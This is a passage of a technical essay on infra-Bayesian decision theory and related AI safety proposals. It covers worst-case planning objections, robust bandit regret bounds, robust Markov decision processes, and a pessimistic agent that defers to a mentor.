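Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty puts no limit on what might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectured that this property was important for learning, but did not know whether the assumption was necessary.

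This is a good defence of the wider theory. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to a hypothesis that allows hidden programs and the remaining weight to one that rules them out. In the example with values of −5 and 1, refusing is worth −5*w* and accepting is worth −4, so the agent refuses whenever *w* is below 0.8. This defence doesn't work for the original version of physicalism, because the bridge transform adds possible hidden programs to every hypothesis.

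According to the critic, Kosoy had also considered accepting the principle, because an AI would have little reason to create suffering if it could use the same resources to create happiness. That might make suffering rare, but it gives the AI no reason to prevent suffering that is a side effect of something it wants and takes no extra resources. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, writing that "every solution I know requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". Physicalism was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

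In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removed the requirement. It replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the possibilities allowed by the agent's belief that have the fewest programs running. Hypotheses can then specify that a program isn't running, and agents can prefer that it doesn't run.

Under the new transform, an agent that knows nothing about how a program's output relates to the physical world concludes that the two are unconnected, and so that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent narrows its belief to a single output, it concludes that the world does run the program. Learning more can therefore bring back a possibility that the agent had ruled out, which the original transform never allows. Confidence based on complete ignorance is a strange result, though it seems easier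 to accept than indifference to torture. No one knows whether it interferes with learning, because there is still no learning theory for physicalist agents.

### Does every option look catastrophic?

The more common objection to worst-case planning is that it paralyses the agent. If the set includes everything that might happen, it includes disasters that could happen whatever the agent does, such as a meteor strike. Similarly, a chess-playing agent that knows only that every position will be legal must assume that any move it makes will lead to its being checkmated. When every option has the same worst case, the maxmin rule gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

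An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst probability distribution its hypothesis allows, not the worst possible outcome. One reader confused the two in asking why anyone should plan around the worst case if it might be a stroke in the next few seconds. A hypothesis can limit the probability of a stroke. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, an option otherwise worth 0.6 is still worth at least 0.599. The objection is stronger when the agent has no such limit.

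Kosoy and Appel's main reply is that a hypothesis under which every action is equally bad doesn't affect the agent's choice, as long as it is only one of several hypotheses in the prior. It adds the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent chooses based on the other hypotheses. The same is true of a hypothesis under which every action is equally good.

But most disasters leave some options slightly better than others. If a meteor is about to hit, saying goodbye to one's family is worth a little and working is worth nothing. The agent's choice then depends on how it represents its uncertainty about the meteor:

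| | If no meteor comes | If one comes | Value with both in one set | Value with 5% on a hypothesis that allows a meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Say goodbye | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.286 |

An agent with a single set spends every day saying goodbye, while an agent with separate hypotheses goes to work and says goodbye only if it gives up very little by doing so.

Another reader feared that a maxmin agent would destroy resources to stop Murphy from using them. Suppose that burning all the available energy is worth 0.2 in both a normal world and a hostile one, while ordinary behaviour is worth 1 in the normal world and 0 in the hostile one. An agent with separate hypotheses for the two worlds burns the energy only if it gives the hostile one a weight above 0.8. Appel added that the agent would probably do better still by acting normally and burning energy only if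 things began to go wrong.

These replies depend on the agent's prior. If the agent considers both "disaster unless you do A" and "disaster unless you do B", it follows whichever has more weight. A Bayesian would do the same, but infra-Bayesianism was meant to help agents that lack the information to assign such weights. In the meteor example, the agent goes on working because it gave only 5% to the hypothesis that allows a meteor. If it had no basis for that number and put both possibilities in one set, it would say goodbye instead.

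Kosoy answers that, given such a prior, infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst only about what they cannot learn. The 2023 critic doubted that this would be enough, and expected that a useful hypothesis would have to limit Murphy in so much detail that no agent could feasibly use it. For some tasks, simple limits such as "every other bit is a 0" are enough, but the critic's doubt is reasonable for an agent acting in the whole world.

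An agent whose options all have a guaranteed minimum of 0 still has no reason to pick the one that would do well in a friendly world, even though the agent will beat its guarantee if the world isn't hostile.

### Replacing the worst-case rule

One reader pointed out that an agent planning for the best case would also one-box in Newcomb's problem if wrong predictions led to infinite punishment. The best case would then be 10 for one-boxing and 1 for taking both boxes. Kosoy agreed, but preferred planning for the worst case because planning for the best case provides no comparable guarantee of performance.

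Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, would solve the meteor problem without separate hypotheses. If the worst case has a weight of 0.75, working is worth 0.15 and saying goodbye is worth 0.09. But the value the agent assigns to a policy would then no longer be a lower bound on how well the policy will do.

The rule also gives values that no infradistribution can represent, because an infradistribution must value a mixture of bets at least as highly as the average of their separate values. Suppose an urn contains balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. With the same weights, a bet on any one colour is worth 0.25, but an equal mixture of all ten bets is worth only 0.1, since its chance of winning is exactly one in ten whatever the proportions.

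Hurwicz's rule also interferes with the Nirvana trick, because the best case for a policy is usually an environment that predicts it wrongly. If the Nirvana reward is infinite, every policy is worth infinity. If the reward is 11, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 11 = 10.25, so the agent would turn down a sure 10.2 to play a game in which it will certainly get 10.

An agent using minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one available in the same environment, also goes to work. Working falls short of the best option by at most 0.02, when the meteor comes, while saying goodbye falls short by up to 0.3, when it doesn't. Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism can reproduce this rule if hypotheses can depend on the agent's utility function. One way is to subtract from each reward the most that any policy could earn in that environment, and then apply maxmin. But then two agents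 with different aims can no longer share a hypothesis about the world. An infinite Nirvana reward also gives every deterministic policy in Newcomb's problem infinite regret, because some other policy would have proved the prediction wrong.

Kosoy also reported an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, maxmin with a suitable hypothesis can express almost any guarantee a designer might want. If the theorem is correct, a designer who finds maxmin too cautious could keep it and change the hypothesis, but would still have to decide which guarantee to choose.

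Another proposal came from a reader who thought the worst-case rule leads to bad choices in a world that is already terrible. Random damage usually makes a city worse, but meteorites falling on a minefield would clear some of the mines. The reader suggested setting utility to 0 at the level that random disturbance eventually produces, and having Murphy push outcomes towards 0 instead of downwards. An agent in a world designed to cause suffering would then expect sabotage to help. The reader did not know how this would affect the theory's proofs, but the change would clearly remove the guarantee. If a policy could lead to either 3 or −5, Murphy would pick the 3 because it is closer to 0, and the agent would plan as if −5 could not happen.

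## Learning when each hypothesis is a set of probabilities

A set of distributions can be so broad that no amount of data narrows it, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. For example, suppose someone repeatedly tosses a coin with the same unknown chance of heads each time, and an agent has to predict the next toss.

### Priors that outlast any evidence

Beta distributions, a standard family of priors for such a coin, describe an opinion with two numbers: *t*, the probability of heads before any tosses, and *s*, the strength of the opinion, measured in tosses. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

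(*h* + *st*) / (*n* + *s*).

The learner in Gelb's example of doubling runs used *t* = 1/2 and *s* = 2.

Suppose the agent's set contains every such prior, and the coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. A prior with *t* = 0.01 and *s* = 990 gives heads a probability of 0.018 after these tosses, while one with *t* = 0.99 and the same strength gives it 0.988. Each prior moves towards the observed frequency as the tosses accumulate, but after any number of tosses the set still contains priors strong enough to have barely moved. The probability of heads therefore still ranges from 0 to 1, so a maxmin agent values a bet on heads at 0, as it did before the first toss.

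Peter Walley avoided this by bounding the set. His model allows every *t* but fixes *s*. With *s* = 2, the probability of heads after 8 heads in 10 tosses lies between 8/12 and 10/12, or 0.67 and 0.83. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, it lies between 0.78 and 0.80. The agent still starts in complete ignorance, with an interval from 0 to 1 for the first toss, but it now learns from the tosses it sees.

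The drawback is that somebody has to choose *s*. With *s* = 20, the interval after 10 tosses would run from 0.27 to 0.93, and the tosses give no reason to prefer one strength to the other. Walley's model also assumes that the chance of heads never changes. If the agent thinks the chance might be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 on each toss, independently of what it was before, it can learn nothing about the next toss from past ones.

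An infra-Bayesian agent chooses a whole policy at the start, but this alone doesn't give it a reason to learn. Suppose it bets on heads or tails at each toss of a coin and wins 1 if it is right. If its only hypothesis is a set containing every possible chance of heads, no policy guarantees more than 1/2 per toss on average, because the chance might be exactly 1/2. Alternating between heads and tails without looking at the results guarantees an average of 1/2 over any even number of tosses. The maxmin rule therefore can't rank a policy that learns above this one, which ignores the data.

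An infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, each a credal set, and tries to learn which one is true. One hypothesis might be that every toss has at least a 0.7 chance of heads, and another that every toss has at most a 0.3 chance. The agent can find out which of these fits the data and then earn at least 0.7 per toss. If the first hypothesis is true, the agent doesn't expect to learn the exact chance of heads on the next toss, since the hypothesis allows it to change between 0.7 and 1 at any time and for any reason.

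### The robust bandit game

The simplest setting for this kind of learning is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the result of each choice. In the usual version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) replaces each distribution with a credal set. Kosoy's later papers call these problems robust bandits.

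A hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm, and the agent knows what reward each outcome brings. At the start, an adversary picks one hypothesis from a known class to be the true one, without telling the agent. Each round then has three steps:

1. The agent picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
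3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward.

The adversary can pick differently every round and can react to everything that has happened so far.

An arm's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. Let *V** be the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The agent's regret over *T* rounds is

*R* = *T* × *V** − its expected total reward.

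The agent learns successfully if, whichever hypothesis is true, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret is √*T*, for example, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

### A benchmark that is easy to meet

This regret compares the agent only with what it could have guaranteed. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change every round. The agent knew that arm 1 paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The best value it could guarantee was 0.4, by choosing arm 2.

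Suppose arm 1 in fact pays with probability 0.7 in every round and arm 2 with probability 0.4. An agent that always picks arm 2 earns an average of 0.4 per round. It has zero regret, even though over 1,000 rounds it earns about 300 less than it would have earned on arm 1.

Aryal and colleagues consider this the correct behaviour. An adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched.

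But although the benchmark permits the agent to ignore arm 1, it doesn't require it to. With only two arms, the agent can have both safety and profit. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a robust bandit with finitely many arms reduces to an older problem, the adversarial bandit, which has a standard algorithm called Exp3. It picks arms at random and gradually favours those that have paid well. Whatever the adversary does, Exp3's expected total falls short of the best single arm's by at most order √*T*. In a long game of this example, it would earn close to 0.4 per round at worst, even if an adversary lured it to arm 1, and close to 0.7 if arm 1 kept paying with probability 0.7.

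### Why accept the weaker benchmark?

Exp3's shortfall grows with the number of arms, so Exp3 gives no useful guarantee when there are infinitely many. Other algorithms for adversarial bandits can handle infinitely many arms, but only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. Kosoy defends her benchmark with the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day, where neither approach works.

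In her simplified version, residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and each route crosses the same main road at a different junction. The city wants to reduce the time drivers spend at red lights. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but the share going to each place depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. There are infinitely many possible timings for the lights, and a small change in timing might send everyone to the beach, so the reward need not vary smoothly with the arm.

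The city can still learn the average number of leisure trips and the average amount of traffic on the main road, which are enough to find the timing with the best guaranteed outcome. If both junctions use the same timing, residents wait equally long on either route, so it doesn't matter how they divide their trips. A city that could predict each day's split would do better, but Kosoy's definition of regret doesn't include that difference.

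Comparing the agent with the best guarantee also avoids a problem that can arise when it makes several decisions in a row. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a theorem that when an agent's actions change the state of its surroundings, its regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps it takes before starting again.

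The benchmark also becomes more demanding as the agent's hypotheses become more specific. Suppose the class in the two-armed example also contains the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6. If that hypothesis is true, so is the original one, since both allow what is happening. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis must then earn about 0.6 per round. As Appel and Kosoy put it, such an agent does at least about as well as the most optimistic of its true hypotheses guarantees.

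I find this the best of the three defences, because it answers the complaint that the agent always prepares for the worst. But this defence is limited, because the agent can have zero regret while ignoring any regularity that none of its hypotheses describes, and infra-Bayesianism is meant for worlds with many such regularities.

### Regret bounds for linear problems

Kosoy proved that an agent can keep its regret to the order of √*N* over *N* rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. Her theorem has four main conditions:

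- Each credal set limits only the average outcome, so it contains every distribution with a permitted average.
- The limits are equations, such as "leisure trips average 0.6", and not inequalities.
- A fixed number of coordinates describes each hypothesis, and the equations depend linearly on these coordinates.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it.

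Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what happens within it. It starts with all the hypotheses and picks the one with the highest guaranteed value. It plays the best arm under that hypothesis repeatedly until the average outcome lets it narrow the candidates substantially. It then picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value.

This works because the chosen hypothesis predicts a reward of at least *V** while the true one is still a candidate. If the arm yields as much as predicted, the agent meets its benchmark even if the hypothesis is false, so it doesn't need to find out which hypothesis is true. If the arm yields less, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis and the agent can discard it.

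The constant in front of √*N* can be very large. It grows with the square of the number of coordinates, and it also depends on how close the equations come to just touching the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes fill a ball of radius 1 and the hypothesis restricts the average outcome to a plane. If the plane just touches the ball, only one average is possible. If it moves inwards by 0.005, the possible averages form a disc of radius 0.1. An error of 0.005 in the plane's position therefore leads to an error 20 times as large in the estimate of the worst case. Kosoy proved that some dependence on the angle between the plane and the set of outcomes is unavoidable.

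The hypothesis in the two-armed example was that a probability lies between two limits. Kosoy's main theorem excludes inequalities, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to learn those limits from rewards alone. She reports that simple problems of this kind often have poor regret bounds. She also constructed a family of problems, with equations that come close to being inequalities, in which regret over a suitable number of rounds must grow at least as fast as *N* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1), where *D* is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions, that is *N* to the power 0.9, so the average shortfall hardly shrinks. Exp3 avoids the problem when there are only a few arms.

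Kosoy proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of *N*, rather than with √*N*, if there is a clear enough gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms. The gap is clear enough if the best arm's worst case beats every inferior arm's best case by a fixed margin. The two-armed example doesn't meet that condition, since arm 2 guarantees only 0.4 and arm 1 might yield 0.7.

### Which problems can an agent learn?

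Appel and Kosoy looked for a general test of whether a class of hypotheses is learnable, meaning that some algorithm keeps regret below *T* raised to a fixed power less than 1. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient from work on ordinary bandits. It measures how large a shortfall the agent must risk under hypotheses that its observations can barely tell apart from its current estimate. The class is learnable if the agent can estimate well and the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the observations get better at telling hypotheses apart. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class.

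Hypotheses that are credal sets can be told apart in only one direction, because a vague hypothesis can produce any data that a more precise one inside it could, but not vice versa. Appel and Kosoy therefore replaced the usual distance between two distributions with a one-way distance between sets, which is zero whenever the first set lies inside the second.

Appel and Kosoy also needed a way to estimate what will happen, and built one that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some money, and the market's odds are the agent's current prediction. If the prediction lies outside the true hypothesis's credal set, the bettor for that hypothesis profits on average. The odds keep the total amount of money constant, so no bettor can profit forever, and the prediction can't stay far outside the true set for long. If each round's error is measured from 0 to 1 and there are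 1,000 hypotheses, the total error is at most about 12 with at least 99% probability. This limit doesn't increase with the number of rounds.

Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. The market needs this bettor because the agent can expect too much reward even when the prediction fits the true hypothesis. For example, suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The hypothesis's own bettor makes no money because 0.9 fits the hypothesis, but the pessimistic bettor profits until the prediction falls.

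For linear robust bandits, these methods give regret of order √*T*, with a constant proportional to the number of coordinates. They also apply to problems with states, where an agent acts in repeated episodes of fixed length. In each state, each action has a credal set of distributions over the next state and reward. With *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, regret over *T* episodes is of order *H*√(*S*³*AT*), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work had achieved regret of order *T*^(2/3).

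This bound is still useful only for very long runs. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it is about 1,265 × √*T*, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent can't lose more than 1 per episode in this setting, so the bound adds nothing to that limit until there are more than 1.6 million episodes. A real agent might learn much faster than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Appel and Kosoy didn't try to make their algorithms computationally efficient, so an agent using them might have enough data to choose well but still be unable to compute its choice in a reasonable time.

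### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak described the first class of these linear problems with infinitely many arms for which they could prove that a learner can have both low regret and a short computing time. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and fixed linear equations connect the arm to the average outcome. As before, the equations must not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes. The learner's regret is of order √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, and its computing time is polynomial in *T* and the size of the problem. No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require regret of that order.

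The method treats an arm and its average outcome as a single point in a larger space. Under the true hypothesis, all the possible points lie on a flat surface, which the learner doesn't know. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the combinations it has learned to expect. In a simpler version of the algorithm, which plays in blocks of fixed length, the learner goes through these steps:

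1. If some arm has no expected outcome inside the ellipsoid, it tries that arm.
2. Otherwise, it takes the arm whose worst expected outcome pays the most.
3. It plays the arm for a whole block and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts small, so at first the learner considers only a few of the outcomes that the adversary could choose, and its estimates of the worst case are optimistic. Each surprise stretches the ellipsoid, multiplying its volume by more than 1.4. The volume can't grow without limit, so surprises are rare. In a block without a surprise, the arm's reward is roughly what the learner expected, which is close to *V** or better. The learner never discovers outcomes that the adversary could choose but never does, and this does the learner no harm.

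Fixed-length blocks waste time because the learner must finish a block even when the outcomes are already far from what it expected. This version's regret is of order *T* to the power 2/3, or about 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. The improved version replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a gradual penalty and ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the regret to about 1,000. According to Kosoy and Pathak, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from their notes.

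Choosing the arm is the hard part of the computation, because the learner must maximize over arms a value that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique, to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. The result is a single maximization problem, which in the simpler version has nine quadratic constraints regardless of the number of dimensions. A known algorithm solves such problems efficiently when the number of constraints is fixed.

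Small changes to the setting make learning NP-hard, which means that an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one:

| Change to the linear problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| Arms fill a simplex | Efficient, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| Arms fill a general polytope | NP-hard |
| The equations multiply arm, outcome and hypothesis together | NP-hard |

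The most awkward hardness result is for outcomes that fill a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to any number of dimensions. The possible probability distributions over a finite list of results, such as the colours of the balls in an urn, form a simplex. The efficient learner therefore doesn't extend to arbitrary linear equations about those probabilities, which are one of the most natural ways to write a partial hypothesis.

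In all the NP-hard cases in the table, planning is the hard part. Even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would struggle to work out which arm has the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not be enough. These results cover only the worst problems of each kind, so they don't show whether typical ones are manageable.

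None of these learners uses the infra-Bayesian update rule. Each keeps a set of candidate hypotheses, a betting market or an ellipsoid, and none records what the agent would have earned on histories that didn't happen. This supports Kosoy's own doubt about whether good guarantees require the rule.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

All of these theorems depend on the agent being able to recover from mistakes. In the bandit results, the true hypothesis assigns the same credal sets to the arms in every round, so the best guaranteed value is still available after any mistake. In the results for problems with states, each new episode starts from the beginning. None of the theorems covers traps, actions that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve.

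Traps are difficult for any theory of learning. Suppose an agent faces two buttons. Under one hypothesis, the left button gives a reward of 1 every round and the right button ends all future rewards. Under the other, the buttons are reversed. Whichever button the agent presses first, it loses all future rewards under one of the hypotheses, and if it presses neither, it gets no reward. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*, under at least one hypothesis. This is true whether the hypotheses are single distributions or sets.

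Credal sets help in a limited way. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the left button gives a reward of 0.4 per round and the right button might give 1 or end all future reward. The most an agent can guarantee is then 0.4 per round, so an agent that never presses the right button has no regret. The difficulty returns when the class also contains the hypothesis that the right button is safe and gives 1. The agent can't rule this out without pressing the button, and if the hypothesis is true and the agent never presses it, its regret is 0.6 per round. A useful theorem would have to describe classes in which an agent can recognize a trap before falling into it, and these papers don't provide one.

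### Experiments with simple bandits

In their workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on bandit problems where its caution affects its reward. In these problems, only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next.

In the two-armed example with known limits, Aryal and colleagues' agent always picked arm 2. At worst, arm 2 earns 0.3 less per round than the better arm, and arm 1 earns 0.5 less. They compared their agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme case, some of which picked arm 1. But as they acknowledge, a Bayesian who considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also have picked arm 2, since its average is 0.6 and arm 1's is 0.5. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior, but not that a sensible prior would have led to a worse choice.

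They also note that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds when measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true environment. By Kosoy's measure, the same agent playing the same arm has zero regret.

Their other experiment has a milder trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm gives rewards more often. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 on each pull. The game continues after a catastrophe, so the loss is large but not irreversible. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull.

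The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward, but it put the safe and risky worlds in one set without assigning them probabilities. The greedy Bayesian agent had probabilities both for which arm gave more reward and for whether the world was risky, and it always took the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
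|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing to know how common risky worlds were. The Bayesian with the wrong prior did far worse. Exploring with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it, barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

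The prior had to be very wrong to do this damage. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% per pull, each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world lowers the expected payoff by 10. Once the Bayesian knows which arm has the higher reward, it expects 0.7 − 10*a* from that arm and 0.3 from the other, where *a* is its probability that the world is risky. It pulls the higher-reward arm only if *a* is below 0.04.

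The experiment also doesn't test non-realizability, the problem that infra-Bayesianism was designed to solve. Even the badly mistaken Bayesian gave the true world a weight of 1%, and a single catastrophe was enough to convince it. A rate of 0.65 is close to what we would expect from an agent that pulls the trapped arm until its first catastrophe, since the chance of at least one in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If the true world had not been among its hypotheses, the Bayesian might have had none that explained the loss.

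In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose that arm in about 99 rounds out of 100. A median can hide rare disasters, but including them doesn't reverse the comparison. If 1 world in 100 is risky and the Bayesian agent's regret there is about 600, its average regret rises by only about 6.

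The agent learned which arm gave more reward but avoided it because that arm might be trapped. It never learned whether the world was safe, because it kept both possibilities in a single set and had stopped pulling the arm that would have let it distinguish them. If the safe and risky worlds were separate hypotheses, each would need a weight, and the agent would then choose as the greedy Bayesian does. With a weight above 4% on the risky world, it would avoid the higher-reward arm even in safe worlds, and with a smaller weight it would keep pulling that arm until the first catastrophe.

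## Other AI safety proposals that use sets of models

Several other proposals have an agent prepare for the worst model in a set. Their sets come from different sources than those in infra-Bayesianism, and some proposals update the set in ways that make the agent reverse its plans, as in the urn game.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step, the agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ below 1. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly, so the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of possible probabilities.

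*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) suggests that the set could consist of error bars around observed frequencies. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its guaranteed return. The designer fixes the set before the agent acts, and in the basic model it doesn't change as the agent gains experience.

In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such problems if an adversary can choose the worst transition separately for each state and action. Let *C*(*s*, *a*) be the set of transition probabilities for action *a* in state *s*. The value of a state is then

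*V*(*s*) = the maximum over *a* of the minimum over *C*(*s*, *a*) of the expectation of *r* + γ*V*(*s*′),

where *r* is the reward and *s*′ is the next state. A bad choice in one place doesn't limit the adversary anywhere else, so all these separate minima belong to a single member of the overall set. The agent can start from any guess for *V* and apply the formula repeatedly, which shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ each time. This is the economists' rectangularity, with states and actions in place of announcements, and it keeps plans consistent for the same reason.

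It is also over-cautious for the same reason. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability *p*, and the second leads there with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise the agent reaches a bad state, worth 0. Either way it then returns to the start and chooses again. With γ = 0.9, the best guaranteed return depends heavily on the set:

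| Set of models | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| *p* is either 0 or 1 | 4.29 |
| *p* is anything from 0 to 1 | 2.37 |
| Each action has its own unknown probability | 0 |

In the first row, the agent picks an action at random, sees where it leads, and from then on knows which action is right. The second row adds every average of those two models, because a credal set must include them. One of these averages is *p* = 1/2, where the agent has nothing to learn and can do no better than choose at random forever. The third row shows the kind of set that the 2005 papers used. In its worst case, both actions always lead to the bad state, even though each of the two original models has one action that never fails.

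*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) lists several weaker conditions that researchers proposed because of this over-caution. The most common one lets the adversary choose separately for each state but keeps the links between actions in the same state, as in the second row. Under this condition, the agent can still plan step by step but may have to randomize.

Links between different states are harder to preserve. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, a fair coin flip sends the agent to room A or room B. In room A it has no choice and earns 1 − *p* on average. In room B it can choose between 0 and a gamble worth 2*p* − 1 on average. The same unknown *p* applies in both rooms.

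| Plan for room B | If *p* = 0 | If *p* = 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gamble with probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The agent plans to randomize because its losses in one room are offset by gains in the other. Once it is in room B, it could lose 1/2 on average by randomizing, so it takes 0 instead. This is the same reversal as in the urn game, though Grand-Clément uses the example to show that when the starting state is random, the best policy can depend on the starting probabilities. If *p* can differ between the rooms, gains in one no longer have to offset losses in the other, so the agent plans to take 0 from the start and there is no reversal.

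Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. A traveller moves between *n* towns along one-way roads, with no choices to make, and earns 1 each time she is in her home town. The set contains every assignment of probabilities to the roads in which the probabilities of leaving each town add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of entering it. An adversary lowers her earnings by keeping her away from home, but the condition on entering means that she gets back within *n* steps on average. Her discounted earnings are therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can push them that low exactly when some route visits every town once and then comes home. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a route exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

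The condition on entering links the towns. If the designer dropped it to make the set rectangular, the worst case would be easy to find, but it would be the worst case of a different problem, in which the adversary might be able to trap the traveller in a loop that never passes through her home town. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* adds that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard when the set is unrestricted.

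Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular sets are the only ones for which step-by-step planning always works. Some other sets allow it when rewards don't depend on the next state, but for each of these, some rectangular set gives the same worst-case values, so the designer gains nothing by avoiding rectangularity. They note that designers can still use approximation methods, or algorithms for sets with special structure.

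Aryal and colleagues note that in robust Markov decision processes, the environment typically does not depend on the agent's policy, which rules out predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. Appel and Kosoy's learning results for problems with states also use sets of the 2005 kind, but their agent has to learn which sets are correct.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that a robust agent needs error bars for every state before it starts, including the disastrous states it is supposed to avoid. Somebody would have to visit those states to get them. Their own agent starts with a prior over a very large class of world-models and builds its set from that. At each step it does the following:

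1. It updates the probability of every model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward from now on, over the models it has kept.
4. It takes that policy's next action, or lets a mentor act instead.

The mentor is a human or some policy that the designers already trust. Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it might never find out what works without help. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. The agent asks for help when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or when its worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove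 that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to 0.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If such an event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, and β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause it. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it.

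The proof uses a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens, and after that gives a reward of 0 forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the truth. Its probability is therefore unlikely ever to fall far below where it started, and a large enough β keeps it in the set. While it is there, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. If the false model's prior probability is *w*, the theorem holds with probability at least

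1 − (1 − β)/*w*.

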